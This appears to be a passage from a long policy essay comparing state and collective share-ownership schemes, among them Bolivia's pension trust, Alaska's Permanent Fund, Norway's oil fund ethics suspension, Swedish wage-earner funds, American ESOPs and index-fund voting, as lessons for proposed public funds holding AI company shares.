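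The ownership they gave up was also worth less than it sounds. Roughly 3.5 million people had been adults at the end of 1995, so $700 million came to about $200 each, less than one year's Bonosol. They couldn't sell the shares or vote them, and the Bonosol was a fixed sum that did not rise with profits. They did have a claim to any surplus, which was meant to go into individual pension accounts, according to Quintana's *La capitalización boliviana 1994-2005*. But there might never have been a surplus, because the fund already struggled to afford the Bonosol.

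Their main loss was protection against a government that wanted to stop the payment. Before 2006, it would have had to cut a benefit and also explain what it was doing with other people's dividends. Afterwards, it only had to change a budget. No government has abolished the benefit, probably because old people vote. Their votes may be a better safeguard than the trust was, since the trust failed within a few days.

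It is harder to say whether the citizens consented. Two thirds of voters approved, and most of them must have been beneficiaries. But in an ordinary company, a two-thirds majority can't give away the other third's shares. Those who voted no got the same promise as everyone else and no compensation. Without shares in their own names, they would have found it hard to sue.

In May 2023 a state agency, the Gestora Pública, replaced the pension managers. The state now votes the shares in the energy companies, pays the old-age benefit and manages the workers' savings, so a Bolivian with a complaint about any of these has to take it to the government.

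## State wealth funds in Alaska and Norway

Bolivia's government took over its citizens' energy shares in one working day, because a new law could override the old one. Alaska and Norway have kept oil money in state funds for decades without anyone looting it, and people who propose AI funds cite these two most often. But both governments have set rules aside when following them became expensive. Alaska has not followed its own dividend formula since 2015. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended ethical rules that might have led its fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

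### Principal, earnings and dividend in Alaska

Alaskan voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least 25% of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals must go into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. Under *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), a state supreme court ruling, only another constitutional amendment could let the state spend the principal. An amendment requires a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber and approval by voters.

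In Alaska, the fund's income has much weaker protection than its principal. The constitution sends the income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and a statute instead puts it in a separate account called the earnings reserve. Legislators can spend this money through the ordinary budget.

Alaska's yearly dividend is set by legislation, not by the constitution. The legislature's first version, in 1980, paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 every eligible resident received $1,000. The formula that followed takes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion a year for five years, 21% of the $25 billion total would be $5.25 billion. Half of that, divided among 600,000 people, would be $4,375 each.

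### The 2016 veto and the court's answer

The legislature followed the formula for more than three decades. Then oil prices crashed and the state's revenue fell sharply. In May 2016 legislators approved the usual transfer to the dividend, an estimated $1.362 billion, and in June Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each resident got $1,022. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but they never held one.

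Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends. In an Alaska Legislature document, supporters of two bills to restore the money objected that the vetoed half had stayed in the earnings reserve and so had not reduced the deficit. They added that the dividend was meant to protect people from overspending by politicians. That idea is sensible because a person who expects a check every October has a reason to watch what legislators do with the fund. The protection worked as long as oil paid for both the checks and the government.

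Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, without a yearly vote that a governor could veto. The supreme court disagreed in August 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a fixed purpose, because its framers wanted every program to justify its budget each year. Justice Winfree wrote that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. The dividend must therefore "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

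After the ruling, Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.145. Disposition of income* (2018) still required the fund's managers to transfer half of the distributable income to the dividend each year. But they can't transfer the money until the legislature appropriates it, and the legislature can appropriate less than the formula sets.

### A rule for the draw but not for the split

With oil revenue down, the state began to rely on the fund to pay for government. The fund's trustees had "implored" legislators to adopt a rule for how much they would take, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *The Alaska Legislature is poised to change the way the Permanent Fund* (2018). The resulting law, Senate Bill 26, limited the yearly draw to 5.25% of the fund's average value over five years, and to 5% from July 2021. The Sanders bill also uses the 5% rate.

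The law doesn't divide the draw between dividends and public services. Representative Neal Foster said that would be "left to future legislatures", according to Alaska Public Media's *Lawmakers pass Permanent Fund draw spar over PFD effect* (2018). The limit on the draw doesn't bind later legislatures. The Alaska Department of Law (2018) advised Walker that, after the Wielechowski ruling, the law could only guide them. A more recent bill, Alaska Legislature's *SB 274*, would lower the draw in steps to 4.5%, but another bill could raise it.

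For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the draw is about $4 billion. The Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026) calculates it as 5% of $79.9 billion, the average of five year-end balances. The enacted budget gave about $674 million to the dividend, or 17% of the draw. In 2024 negotiators settled on 25%, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024).

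Alaska's payments have varied widely from year to year. *A Stimulus Checks Program That Paid $3,284 in Recent Years* (Loria, 2026) lists $3,284 for 2022, including energy relief, $1,312 for 2023 and $1,702 for 2024. The $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). In October 2026, nearly 600,000 residents began to receive another $1,000, plus $200 in energy relief (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

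Keithley (2026), who campaigns for full dividends, writes in *The Friday column* that the old formula would have paid roughly $3,900 per person in 2026. The estimate in the governor's December 2025 budget was about $3,650. Keithley's later figure is probably higher because the fund then had record income. At $3,900 each, a family of four would have received $15,600 instead of the $4,800 it got.

### The case for spending it on schools

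Legislators who voted for smaller dividends spent the money on services that residents use. The fund supplies about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), and Alaska has neither an income tax nor a statewide sales tax. In KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Senate President Gary Stevens argues that residents would have to pay one of those taxes without the fund, so the dividend is "more than just a check". Senator Bert Stedman, who helps write the budget, says the state has schools that are "literally falling apart", and journalists had found that the state badly underfunded their maintenance.

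A full dividend would also have been hard to pay for. In April 2026 the state House considered one of roughly $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from a $3 billion savings account. Three minority Republicans joined the majority to remove the full dividend from the budget, as KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports. The House chose about $1,500 and added $148 million for public schools.

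The best argument against the cuts is that they take a larger share of income from poorer families. Every resident loses the same amount, so the $10,800 that the family of four missed is about 22% of an income of $50,000 but 2% of an income of $500,000. The economist Matthew Berman has called the cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A sales tax would also collect money from visitors and out-of-state workers, who lose nothing when the dividend shrinks. Defenders of the cuts reply that the federal government taxes dividends, so part of any larger payment would leave Alaska. Keithley says the cuts still cost 80% of Alaskan families more than the alternatives would.

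Cutting the dividend spares legislators an unpopular vote for a tax, and poor families bear most of the burden. It is still a weak example of capture, because the fund's beneficiaries receive the money in another form and can vote the legislators out. What those voters want is unclear. *First the House budget had no PFD* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that they twice elected Mike Dunleavy, who proposed the formula dividend in all eight of his budgets, and also elected legislatures that rejected it every time.

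### Attempts to settle the question

In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed a constitutional amendment to split each year's draw equally between dividends and services. KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula and other pieces* (2026) puts the resulting dividend at about $3,200. The amendment would also have capped the draw at 5% and merged the principal with the earnings reserve. Lawmakers rejected his wider plan, which included a sales tax, as unrealistic. The House had also turned down a constitutional guarantee for the dividend. An opinion piece in the Peninsula Clarion supported that decision, arguing that the payment should not outrank every other need in the state.

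Walker, running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend after one last payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That equals about eight years of payments at the 2026 level but less than three under the formula, and children not yet born would get nothing.

Merging the accounts deserves more attention than it gets, because keeping them separate creates a risk. The state can spend only what is in the earnings reserve, however large the principal grows. The fund's managers expect income of 6.2% a year, not counting gains on assets they haven't sold. The 5% draw and the 2.5% needed to protect the principal from inflation total 7.5%, so the reserve should shrink. The Legislative Finance Division estimates a 33% chance that the reserve will be unable to cover a full draw sometime in the next ten years. If legislators stop protecting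 the principal from inflation when the reserve runs low, the risk falls to 24%.

Alaska could have some $90 billion in its fund and still have too little money for schools. The state constitution stops legislators from spending the principal but doesn't require them to top it up for inflation, and a fixed sum loses about 22% of its purchasing power in ten years of 2.5% inflation. A single account with a constitutional cap on withdrawals would deal with both problems. It would also stop a future legislature from emptying the earnings reserve in one budget, which current law allows.

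### How Norway divides the work

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is worth about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $410,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The fund pays no dividend to individuals. It covers about a quarter of public spending, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, which relays a Reuters report.

Several institutions share control of Norway's fund. Parliament passes the law that governs the fund and decides how much of its money goes into the budget. The finance ministry writes the investment mandate and the ethical guidelines. The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the money and votes the shares through an investment arm. A finance minister who wants the fund to buy shares in a friend's company would therefore have to change a public mandate or persuade the central bank to break it.

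Two other rules make the fund's votes less useful to politicians. The fund, which holds shares in more than 8,600 companies, may own at most 10% of the voting shares of any listed company. It also invests only abroad, so a minister can't use it to choose the chief executive of a large Norwegian employer. An American fund for AI shares could copy the cap but not the ban on domestic investments, since most of the companies it would invest in are American.

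Norway's spending rule, which dates from 2001, allows governments to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation over time. They first estimated that return at 4% a year and have used 3% since 2017. They may spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. If the fund earns 3% after inflation, it can pay out 3% a year forever without losing purchasing power. But the rule is a political agreement, and any majority in parliament could exceed it in the next budget, so Norway's principal has weaker legal protection than Alaska's. The principal has survived because the main parties support the rule and because oil revenue spared the country from choosing between preserving the fund and paying for schools.

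### The ethics council and Caterpillar

Parliament also set ethical limits in 2004. The fund may not own companies that make key parts of nuclear weapons, for example, or that contribute to serious violations of human rights. Until November 2025 an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones to exclude. Norges Bank's board made the final decision and usually agreed. After the fund had sold its shares, the council published its full reasoning so outsiders could check it.

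In August 2025 the fund followed the council's advice and sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar, because the Israeli army used the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*. The Bulgarian news site Investor.bg reports that leading Republicans called for punitive tariffs on Norway and visa restrictions on the fund's managers.

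The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, worried that the council might next recommend selling several of the world's largest technology companies, which also did business with the Israeli government. He told Bloomberg that the Caterpillar sale risked setting a "template" (*Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause*, 2025). The technology holdings were worth up to $230 billion, about 11% of the fund. He told parliament that seven companies made up 16% of the fund's shares, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*.

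The minority Labour government proposed a suspension early on November 4, 2025, and parliament approved it the same day. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reports that the vote was 85 to 17 in the 169-seat chamber. Labour relied on the support of the conservative opposition, while most of its usual allies opposed the suspension.

Under the temporary rules in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the council may no longer recommend exclusions, and Norges Bank may not order them. The council can still report companies to the bank, which can talk to them, vote against their managers or, within its ordinary mandate, sell its holdings in them. Reuters found that, by October 2026, the fund had not sold any holdings because of the council's information.

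### Were the technology shares at risk?

Stoltenberg said the suspension would avoid a forced sale of shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, says in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that his fear "had no root in reality". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, however, says the council was becoming more likely to recommend excluding large technology companies, partly because of AI.

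Hellestveit's view deserves considerable weight because she knew what the council was working on, though she could speak only for the near future. Norges Bank's board could have refused, so "forced" was too strong a word. The fund would have put the $230 billion from a sale into other shares, so the money would not have been lost. If those shares had earned five percentage points less each year, the cost would have been $11.5 billion a year, or about half a percent of the fund, which is a lot of money for a small country but would not have ruined the fund.

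The danger will grow if a few companies keep getting larger. By October 2026 ten companies made up more than 20% of the fund's shares. A rule against owning harmful companies costs the fund more when it might exclude the companies that produce most of its gains than when it excludes a bulldozer maker. Norway's experience therefore somewhat supports the worry that owning shares in companies makes a government lenient toward them, although the rule Norway relaxed governed its own investments and not the companies.

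### Capture or democratic control?

The suspension was hasty, but it was mostly an exercise of democratic control. The Norwegian people own the fund, and their elected parliament voted in public to change how it invests. Nobody diverted any money, and the government appointed a nine-member committee to review the rules. If an unelected council could force the fund to sell a tenth of its assets against parliament's wishes, people might reasonably complain that the council had captured it.

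The speed of the suspension is harder to defend. In May the finance ministry rejected an opposition proposal to let the fund buy shares in large arms makers. Forbes Hrvatska's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine* reports that its deputy minister said the ethical criteria should not change ad hoc and that a thorough revision would need broad consensus. Six months later the ministry pushed through the suspension in a day. Parliament could have kept the council working during the review and relied on the bank's board to refuse any sale that went too far.

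American pressure may also have played a part. Ingrid Fiskaa, a member of parliament for the Socialist Left Party, said that fear of President Trump's reaction had undoubtedly motivated those who voted for the suspension, which the government denies. More than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, so avoiding a quarrel may well have served Norwegians' interests. But if a fund changes its ethical rules when a foreign government complains, its owners do not fully control it.

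In its October 2026 report, the committee proposed that the council keep studying serious violations but permanently lose its right to recommend exclusions, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). It also favored letting the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers from allied countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The council's chair, Brandtzæg, says that the old arrangement took politics out of exclusions and that he will resign if the changes pass. The government plans to publish its own proposals in spring 2027.

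Brandtzæg has a point. If Norges Bank's investment arm alone decides whether to sell a company's shares and need not publish its reasons, citizens will find it harder to tell an ethical judgment from a diplomatic favor. Parliament could let the bank make the final decision and still require the council to publish its findings on every company it investigates.

### What a majority can change, and what one man took

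In both places a majority of legislators can change the policy but can't easily take the fund's money for themselves. Alaska's legislature can spend the earnings and set the dividend at any level, but spending the principal would require a popular vote. Norway's parliament can rewrite the ethical rules in a day and could legally spend more of the fund than the 3% rule allows, but only openly, in a budget. An AI fund on either model would probably keep its assets safer than the Czech voucher funds did. It would not guarantee anyone a particular income or ensure that rules about how the fund uses its shares still apply when they become costly.

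Malaysia's 1MDB, a state investment company set up in 2009, had far weaker barriers. Najib Razak, the prime minister and finance minister, chaired its advisory board, and its articles required his written approval for major deals. The company borrowed billions and put much of the money into private ventures with no market price. The US Justice Department says officials and their associates diverted more than $4.5 billion, some of it into Najib's bank accounts. When Malaysian authorities investigated in 2015, he replaced the attorney general. Voters removed him in 2018, and Malaysian courts later sent him to prison.

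## Shares held for workers in Sweden and the United States

The funds in Alaska and Norway invest for every citizen. In the 1970s Sweden's largest trade union confederation, LO, proposed funds that would hold shares for the country's workers and gradually take over most of its industry. The funds that parliament eventually created were much weaker and lasted less than ten years. The United States chose a milder form of worker ownership, in which a trustee holds shares in a company for the people who work there.

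### How a fund would come to own half a company

LO's unions bargained for equal pay for equal work, whether or not a particular employer could afford more. Suppose two firms both pay 50 kronor an hour and the more efficient one could afford 60. Its workers give up 10 kronor an hour for the sake of solidarity, but the money goes to the firm's shareholders rather than to lower-paid workers elsewhere. Rudolf Meidner, an LO economist, calls the result "excess profits" in *Employee Investment Funds* (1978). He developed a remedy with his colleagues Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond that was also meant to counter the concentration of wealth and give employees more influence. LO's congress adopted the plan in 1976.

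Each year, a company would issue new shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profit and give them to funds run by unions. The money would stay in the company, so existing owners would bear the cost through dilution.

Suppose a company's yearly profit is 10% of the value of its shares. Each year it issues new shares equal to 2% of the existing ones, so after n years the other owners' part has fallen to 1/1.02ⁿ, which is one half after about 35 years. This assumes a constant rate of profit, no other share issues, and funds that neither sell shares nor buy more. LO's own table, reproduced in *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (Ikebe, 2022), gives the funds 49% after 35 years. By the formula, the funds would own half of a company with a 20% profit in about 18 years, and half of one with a 5% profit in about 70.

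The unions would therefore gain control soonest where the excess profits were largest. They could control a company with less than half of its shares if the rest were spread among many owners. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question* cites projections that employees would have working control of the carmaker Volvo in five years and a majority within 20.

Meidner wanted to value the new shares by the company's assets instead of their market price, because large owners could easily manipulate prices on Sweden's small stock market. This choice would matter a lot for a company whose main asset is software that hardly appears in its accounts. If its yearly profit equaled its recorded assets, it would have to increase its number of shares by 20% each year, and the funds would own half of it in less than four years.

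Meidner's plan also required that the funds' shares carry at least as many votes as other shares. Some old Swedish shares carried 1,000 times as many votes as others in the same company, as the class C shares in Bostrom's example would.

### Why workers would get no shares of their own

Similar plans in West Germany would have given workers individual holdings that they could eventually sell. Meidner recalled deciding against this in 1974, while his train stood in Heidelberg station. An advertisement there showed a bank clerk handing a stock certificate to a beaming worker, and Hedborg asked Meidner whether that was what he wanted.

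Meidner had several reasons for opposing individual shares for workers. Workers who sold their shares would shrink the funds, and the buyers might well be the companies' previous owners. Workers with a personal claim to dividends would also press for high payouts. Shares in their own employer would make workers at profitable firms richer than those elsewhere, which LO's wage policy tried to prevent. Meidner and Hedborg also argued that owning more washing machines or holiday homes would not change who had economic power.

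The funds would never sell their shares, and would spend much of their dividend income on education, research and culture. About 18,000 union members answered a consultation on the proposals, and 95% preferred collective uses to cash for individuals. But the consultation was part of a union study campaign, and members who chose to spend their free time studying the proposals probably favored them more than the average worker did.

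The refusal to pay individuals became a political weakness because workers who would never receive money from the funds had little reason to defend them against abolition. In 1981 the new president of the metalworkers' union demanded "direct links" between the funds and each worker's pocketbook.

### Union officials as owners

Furendal and O'Neill (2022) report in *Work, Justice, and Collective Capital Institutions* that opponents charged that the plan would soon let the labor movement control the economy as well as politics. The voting rules gave some grounds for this charge. The local union at each company would get the first 20% of the votes, and any further votes would go to a fund for the whole industry. The national unions would elect the fund's board, except for one or two members who represented society. If the funds owned 50% of a company, the local union would have 20% of the votes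 and the industry fund 30%, so the people who worked there could be outvoted by a board several steps removed from them.

Meidner didn't want local workers to have all the votes, because they might favor their own company over other workers. To address the fear of bureaucracy, he proposed using the dividends to teach large numbers of members about business and economics, and having members take turns at union duties. This might have helped over a generation, but the officials the training was meant to keep in check would have controlled its funding.

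Another difficulty was that a union that owned most of a company would represent both the workers and the owners. A pay rise would reduce the profits of its own fund, and a worker with a grievance would have to take it to an organization that also helped choose the management. In 1972 West Germany's largest union, IG Metall, rejected profit-sharing funds partly because it expected them to leave less room for wage demands.

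The sociologist Walter Korpi suggested letting all citizens, including pensioners and the unemployed, elect the funds' boards. This would have left the unions free to bargain against the owners. Meidner and Hedborg opposed the idea because they wanted workers to control production and thought the state might interfere.

### The funds Sweden actually built

The Social Democrats lost power in September 1976, three months after LO adopted the plan. nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s* says the funds contributed to the defeat. Ikebe found that most of the business campaigning against the plan came after LO and the party had already weakened it. He blames the plan's failure on the party's leaders, who preferred a mixed economy, and on a membership that could not organize against them. His timeline doesn't rule out business influence, because the leaders may have been trying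 to avoid a fight with business that they expected to lose.

The most important change was that companies would contribute cash instead of shares. Under a 1981 version, they would pay a tax, and the funds would use the money to buy shares. Only about 130 of Sweden's roughly 100,000 joint-stock companies were listed, and 3–6% of listed shares changed hands each year. Owners who felt threatened could refuse to sell.

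Parliament passed a version of this in December 1983. Taxes on profits and wages would finance five regional funds from 1984 to 1990, up to a total of 17.5 billion kronor, or about 2,100 kronor per Swede. The government chose each fund's nine directors, five of whom had to represent unions. No fund could control more than 8% of the votes in a company, so the five together could control at most 40%.

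*Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) concludes that the funds generally met their financial targets but did little for economic democracy compared with the labor laws of the 1970s. The limits on the funds' votes and money made it very hard for union officials to take over industry, and nearly as hard for workers to influence it.

A center-right government took office in 1991 and dissolved the funds. It divided their assets between pension and research funds, so the money continued to serve public purposes, but the workers' representatives lost their votes. As in Bolivia, no beneficiary held shares in their own name, so the government could do this without taking shares from individuals.

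### How an American stock ownership plan works

An employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, gives each worker an account. The company sets up a trust, and a trustee holds the shares for the workers. Owners of private companies often sell their shares to an ESOP when they want to retire. The trust usually has no money of its own, so it borrows to buy the shares.

Suppose the trust borrows $50 million for ten years to buy a company with 500 workers from its owner. Each year the company pays the trust $5 million plus interest, which the trust uses to repay the lender. A tenth of the shares then moves into the workers' accounts, an average of $10,000 per worker at the purchase price. The workers don't put in any savings. When they leave or retire, they receive the cash value of their shares, as the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans explains.

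The workers' greatest risk is overpaying for the company. If it was worth only $40 million, the seller has received $10 million too much, and the workers' own company must repay it. This is tunnelling in a single transaction, and it amounts to $20,000 per worker, although none of them is billed for it.

American pension law restricts deals between a plan and insiders such as the company's officers and directors. According to Mondaq's *The Rise And Fall Of The DOL's Long-Anticipated Proposed Regulation*, most ESOP purchases of private companies would be illegal without an exemption, which applies only if the plan pays no more than "adequate consideration". For unlisted shares, the U.S. Department of Labor (2025) describes this as the fair market value that the trustee or another responsible person determines in good faith. But the company's board normally chooses the trustee, and the seller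 may control the board, so a trustee who bargains too hard may lose future work.

### The price and the votes

In *Brundle v. Wilmington Trust*, a former employee of the security contractor Constellis sued the trustee of its employee stock ownership plan over the price of about $201 million that the plan had paid for the company in 2013. After a trial, a federal judge found that the trustee had let the plan overpay by about $29.8 million, or 15% of the price, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2019. The trustee had relied on a valuation based on forecasts by the company's own managers without examining those forecasts closely enough. It had also accepted a premium for control, although the plan did not get full control of the company.

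One former employee could bring this suit, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no beneficiaries who could sue them. But the appeal ruling came more than five years after the purchase, and a worker who never learns how the appraiser reached the price has little basis for a suit.

Workers' votes are also limited. At a listed company, they can instruct the trustee how to vote the shares in their accounts on every matter. At a private company, federal tax law requires that right only for major events such as a merger, a liquidation or the sale of nearly all the company's assets. An acquirer can often avoid even that vote by buying the shares from the trustee instead of the assets from the company.

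The trustee normally votes on everything else, including the election of directors. In some plans the trustee takes instructions from the board or a committee the board appoints, so the directors can choose who votes on their reelection. An American board can get this power through the plan's own documents, without the workers' proxies that Russian managers needed. Federal law allows a company to give its workers full voting rights, but few owners who are selling on credit want to hand control to their staff before the loan is repaid.

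### The valuation law of 2026

For decades, trustees had no final rule on how to value private shares. The Labor Department proposed one in 1988 but never completed it. It released another in January 2025, and the incoming Trump administration withdrew it four days later. NCEO's *DOL Schedules Valuation Regulations for November 2026* reported a new date for the rules, but they don't seem to have come out yet.

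The U.S. Congress acted first with the *Retire through Ownership Act*, which the House passed by 401 votes to 14 and the president signed on October 15, 2026. The act lets a trustee rely in good faith on an independent appraiser who follows a 1959 tax ruling. The ruling lists factors such as a company's financial condition, its earning capacity and the prices of comparable companies. Most appraisers already used it, so National Law Review's *Effect of the Retire Through Ownership Act on ESOP Transactions* argues that the act largely puts existing practice into law.

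The act leaves the trustee's duties of prudence and loyalty unchanged and doesn't settle when a plan should pay extra for control. Mondaq's *Considering An ESOP?* predicts that future lawsuits will focus more on the appraiser's independence and the forecasts behind the valuation. The Constellis trustee went wrong on these points, and an appraiser can follow the 1959 ruling perfectly and still use forecasts that are much too optimistic.

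The government may also bring fewer cases. Faegre Drinker's *Thinking ESOPs* (2026) reports that the Labor Department told its investigators in April to concentrate on egregious conduct. A price that is 15% too high may not look egregious, so workers will depend more on private lawsuits. Congress could help by requiring companies to show workers the forecasts and appraisal before the sale, and by letting workers elect the trustee or at least veto the board's choice.

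### Have American workers gained?

The National Center for Employee Ownership, a US nonprofit that supports employee ownership, found in 2017 that workers aged 28 to 34 with a stake in their employer had a median household net worth 92% higher than that of similar workers without one. The workers with a stake also earned higher wages and stayed in their jobs longer. Some of the gap may exist because companies that set up employee ownership plans are better employers anyway, but most workers pay nothing for their shares, and many would otherwise have hardly any savings.

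Employee ownership has a small positive effect on company performance. *Employee Ownership and Firm Performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined 102 samples and found a correlation of about 0.04 between the two, which means employee ownership accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance between companies.

In *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, Kim and Ouimet (2014) found that plans with less than 5% of a company's shares tended to benefit both workers and other shareholders. Larger plans brought smaller benefits on average, because companies often used them to save cash on wages or to ally workers with managers against a takeover. In a takeover fight, managers want the workers' shares held by people who will side with management, whether or not the workers would gain from selling.

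Workers who own shares in their employer also risk losing their jobs and savings together. Employees of United Airlines gave up wages in 1994 for 55% of the company, and its bankruptcy in 2002 made the shares nearly worthless. A fund for a whole industry, such as Meidner's, would have spread this risk better.

### Worker ownership and AI companies

Meidner's formula depends on profits, so the funds would get nothing from an AI developer that makes a loss. Newer versions avoid this. In 2019 Britain's Labour Party proposed that companies with more than 250 employees transfer 1% of their shares each year to a workers' fund, whatever their profits. Bernie Sanders proposed 2% a year in his campaign for the 2020 presidential nomination. In October 2025, his Senate staff called for profit sharing and seats for workers on company boards in a report on AI and jobs. His later fund bill shifted the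 emphasis from workers to all citizens.

Labour's plan capped each worker's dividend at £500 a year and sent the rest to a national fund. If an AI company with 5,000 employees paid £10 billion in dividends and a workers' fund owned a tenth of the company, the workers' fund would receive £1 billion. The employees would get £2.5 million of that and the national fund £997.5 million. The public would get almost all the income, but 5,000 well-paid engineers would direct the votes. They might vote well, since they understand the technology, but they would have little reason to put the interests of people whose jobs it replaces ahead of their own.

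Furendal and O'Neill raise a similar concern about the unemployed, who may have lost their jobs to the same technology that makes the remaining workers more productive. They support collective funds but think a revived scheme would have to include the unemployed.

When a US company with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) replaces most of its staff with AI, it eventually cashes out the workers it dismisses. If the automation then triples the company's value, the gain goes to the few who still work there and to any outside shareholders. Letting dismissed workers keep their shares in the plan's trust for another ten years would give them part of that gain, provided the trustee had to represent them as well as the current staff.

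## Index funds and the votes of their investors

An employee stock ownership plan ties workers' savings to one company. Many more people own small stakes in hundreds of companies, including the listed AI companies, through index funds in their pensions and savings accounts. An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, and keeps them while they stay on the list. Savers get dividends and price gains, minus a small fee, but the fund's manager normally votes the shares. Three American managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, hold about a fifth of the US stock market on behalf of their clients.

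Since 2022 these managers have let a growing number of investors choose how their part of a fund votes. The results give some idea of what citizens would do if a national fund offered them votes.

### How 21% of the shares becomes 28% of the votes

Vanguard owns 9.3% of the chipmaker Nvidia, BlackRock 8.0% and State Street 4.1%, according to Investing.com's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. Together they own 21.4%. Simply Wall St puts their stakes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 7.9%, 6.7% and 3.4%, or 18% together.

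Vanguard recently split its investing between two advisers with separate voting teams, so some rankings now list only part of its holdings. Equibles lists the larger adviser as holding 6.4% of Nvidia in June 2026. The split could eventually divide Vanguard's voting power, but both teams follow identical policies for American companies in 2026, according to Westcott's *Vanguard Releases 2026 U.S. Voting Policies*.

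The managers vote almost all of their shares, and many other shareholders don't vote. If a manager owns a fraction s of a company and the holders of a fraction t of the other shares vote, the manager casts s/(s + t(1 − s)) of the votes. A manager with 20% of the shares would cast 26% of the votes if turnout among the rest were 70%. At the same turnout, the three managers' 21.4% of Nvidia would give them 28%.

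That is often enough to decide a contested vote. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals at American companies rose to 27.9% in 2026, so a typical proposal falls about 22 percentage points short of a majority. If the three managers had all voted against such a proposal, they could have passed it by voting for it instead.

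Index funds cannot outvote the founders of Alphabet. The company's class B shares carry ten votes each, class A shares carry one and class C shares carry none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own less than 11% of the stock but control 52% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. BlackRock owns almost 7% of the stock but has only about 2.5% of the votes.

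The ballot at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting included proposals for one vote per share and for board oversight of AI, according to Boardroom Alpha. The founders could have defeated both even if every other shareholder had voted in favor. Mark Zuckerberg has a similar voting majority at Meta. A large vote against the founders can embarrass them, but an index fund can't then sell its shares, because it has to own the companies in its index. A citizens' fund that bought ordinary shares in these companies would also have almost no say in how they are run.

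### Do the managers do too little or have too much power?

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that index fund managers have too little reason to monitor companies, a debate reviewed by Brav, Li and colleagues (2026) in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*. A manager pays the full cost of studying a company but keeps only a small fraction of the benefit. BlackRock's Nvidia shares were worth $443 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to HoldingsIntel's *NVIDIA Corporation*. If better oversight made Nvidia 0.1% more valuable, BlackRock's clients would gain $443 million. If BlackRock charged them 0.05% a year, it would earn about $220,000 more a year, roughly enough to pay one analyst.

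Rival funds that follow the same index would gain just as much from the analyst's work without paying for it, so the work wouldn't attract customers to BlackRock. Managers also have a reason to defer to executives. Companies choose who runs their employees' retirement savings, and a manager that often votes against chief executives may lose that business.

The voting records are consistent with this, but don't prove it. In the Vanguard funds that Brav and colleagues studied, Vanguard voted against the boards' recommendations only 0.4% to 1.2% of the time. State Street Investment Management sided with boards on about 82% of management's proposals in 2025, though that figure covers some 60 countries. Two thirds of those proposals were to elect directors or handle routine business such as approving dividends, where even a diligent shareholder would usually agree with the board.

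John Coates, another law professor, has the opposite worry. He fears that about a dozen unelected people at the largest financial institutions could control most of the economy. Bebchuk and Hirst also expect the managers' power to grow. They estimated that the three could cast about 34% of the votes at S&P 500 companies within a decade.

The two criticisms are compatible. A manager that rarely challenges a company still has the votes, and anyone who gains influence over the manager can use them. For a beneficiary, a lazy manager with a quarter of the votes may be more dangerous than an active one, because it has little reason to resist that influence.

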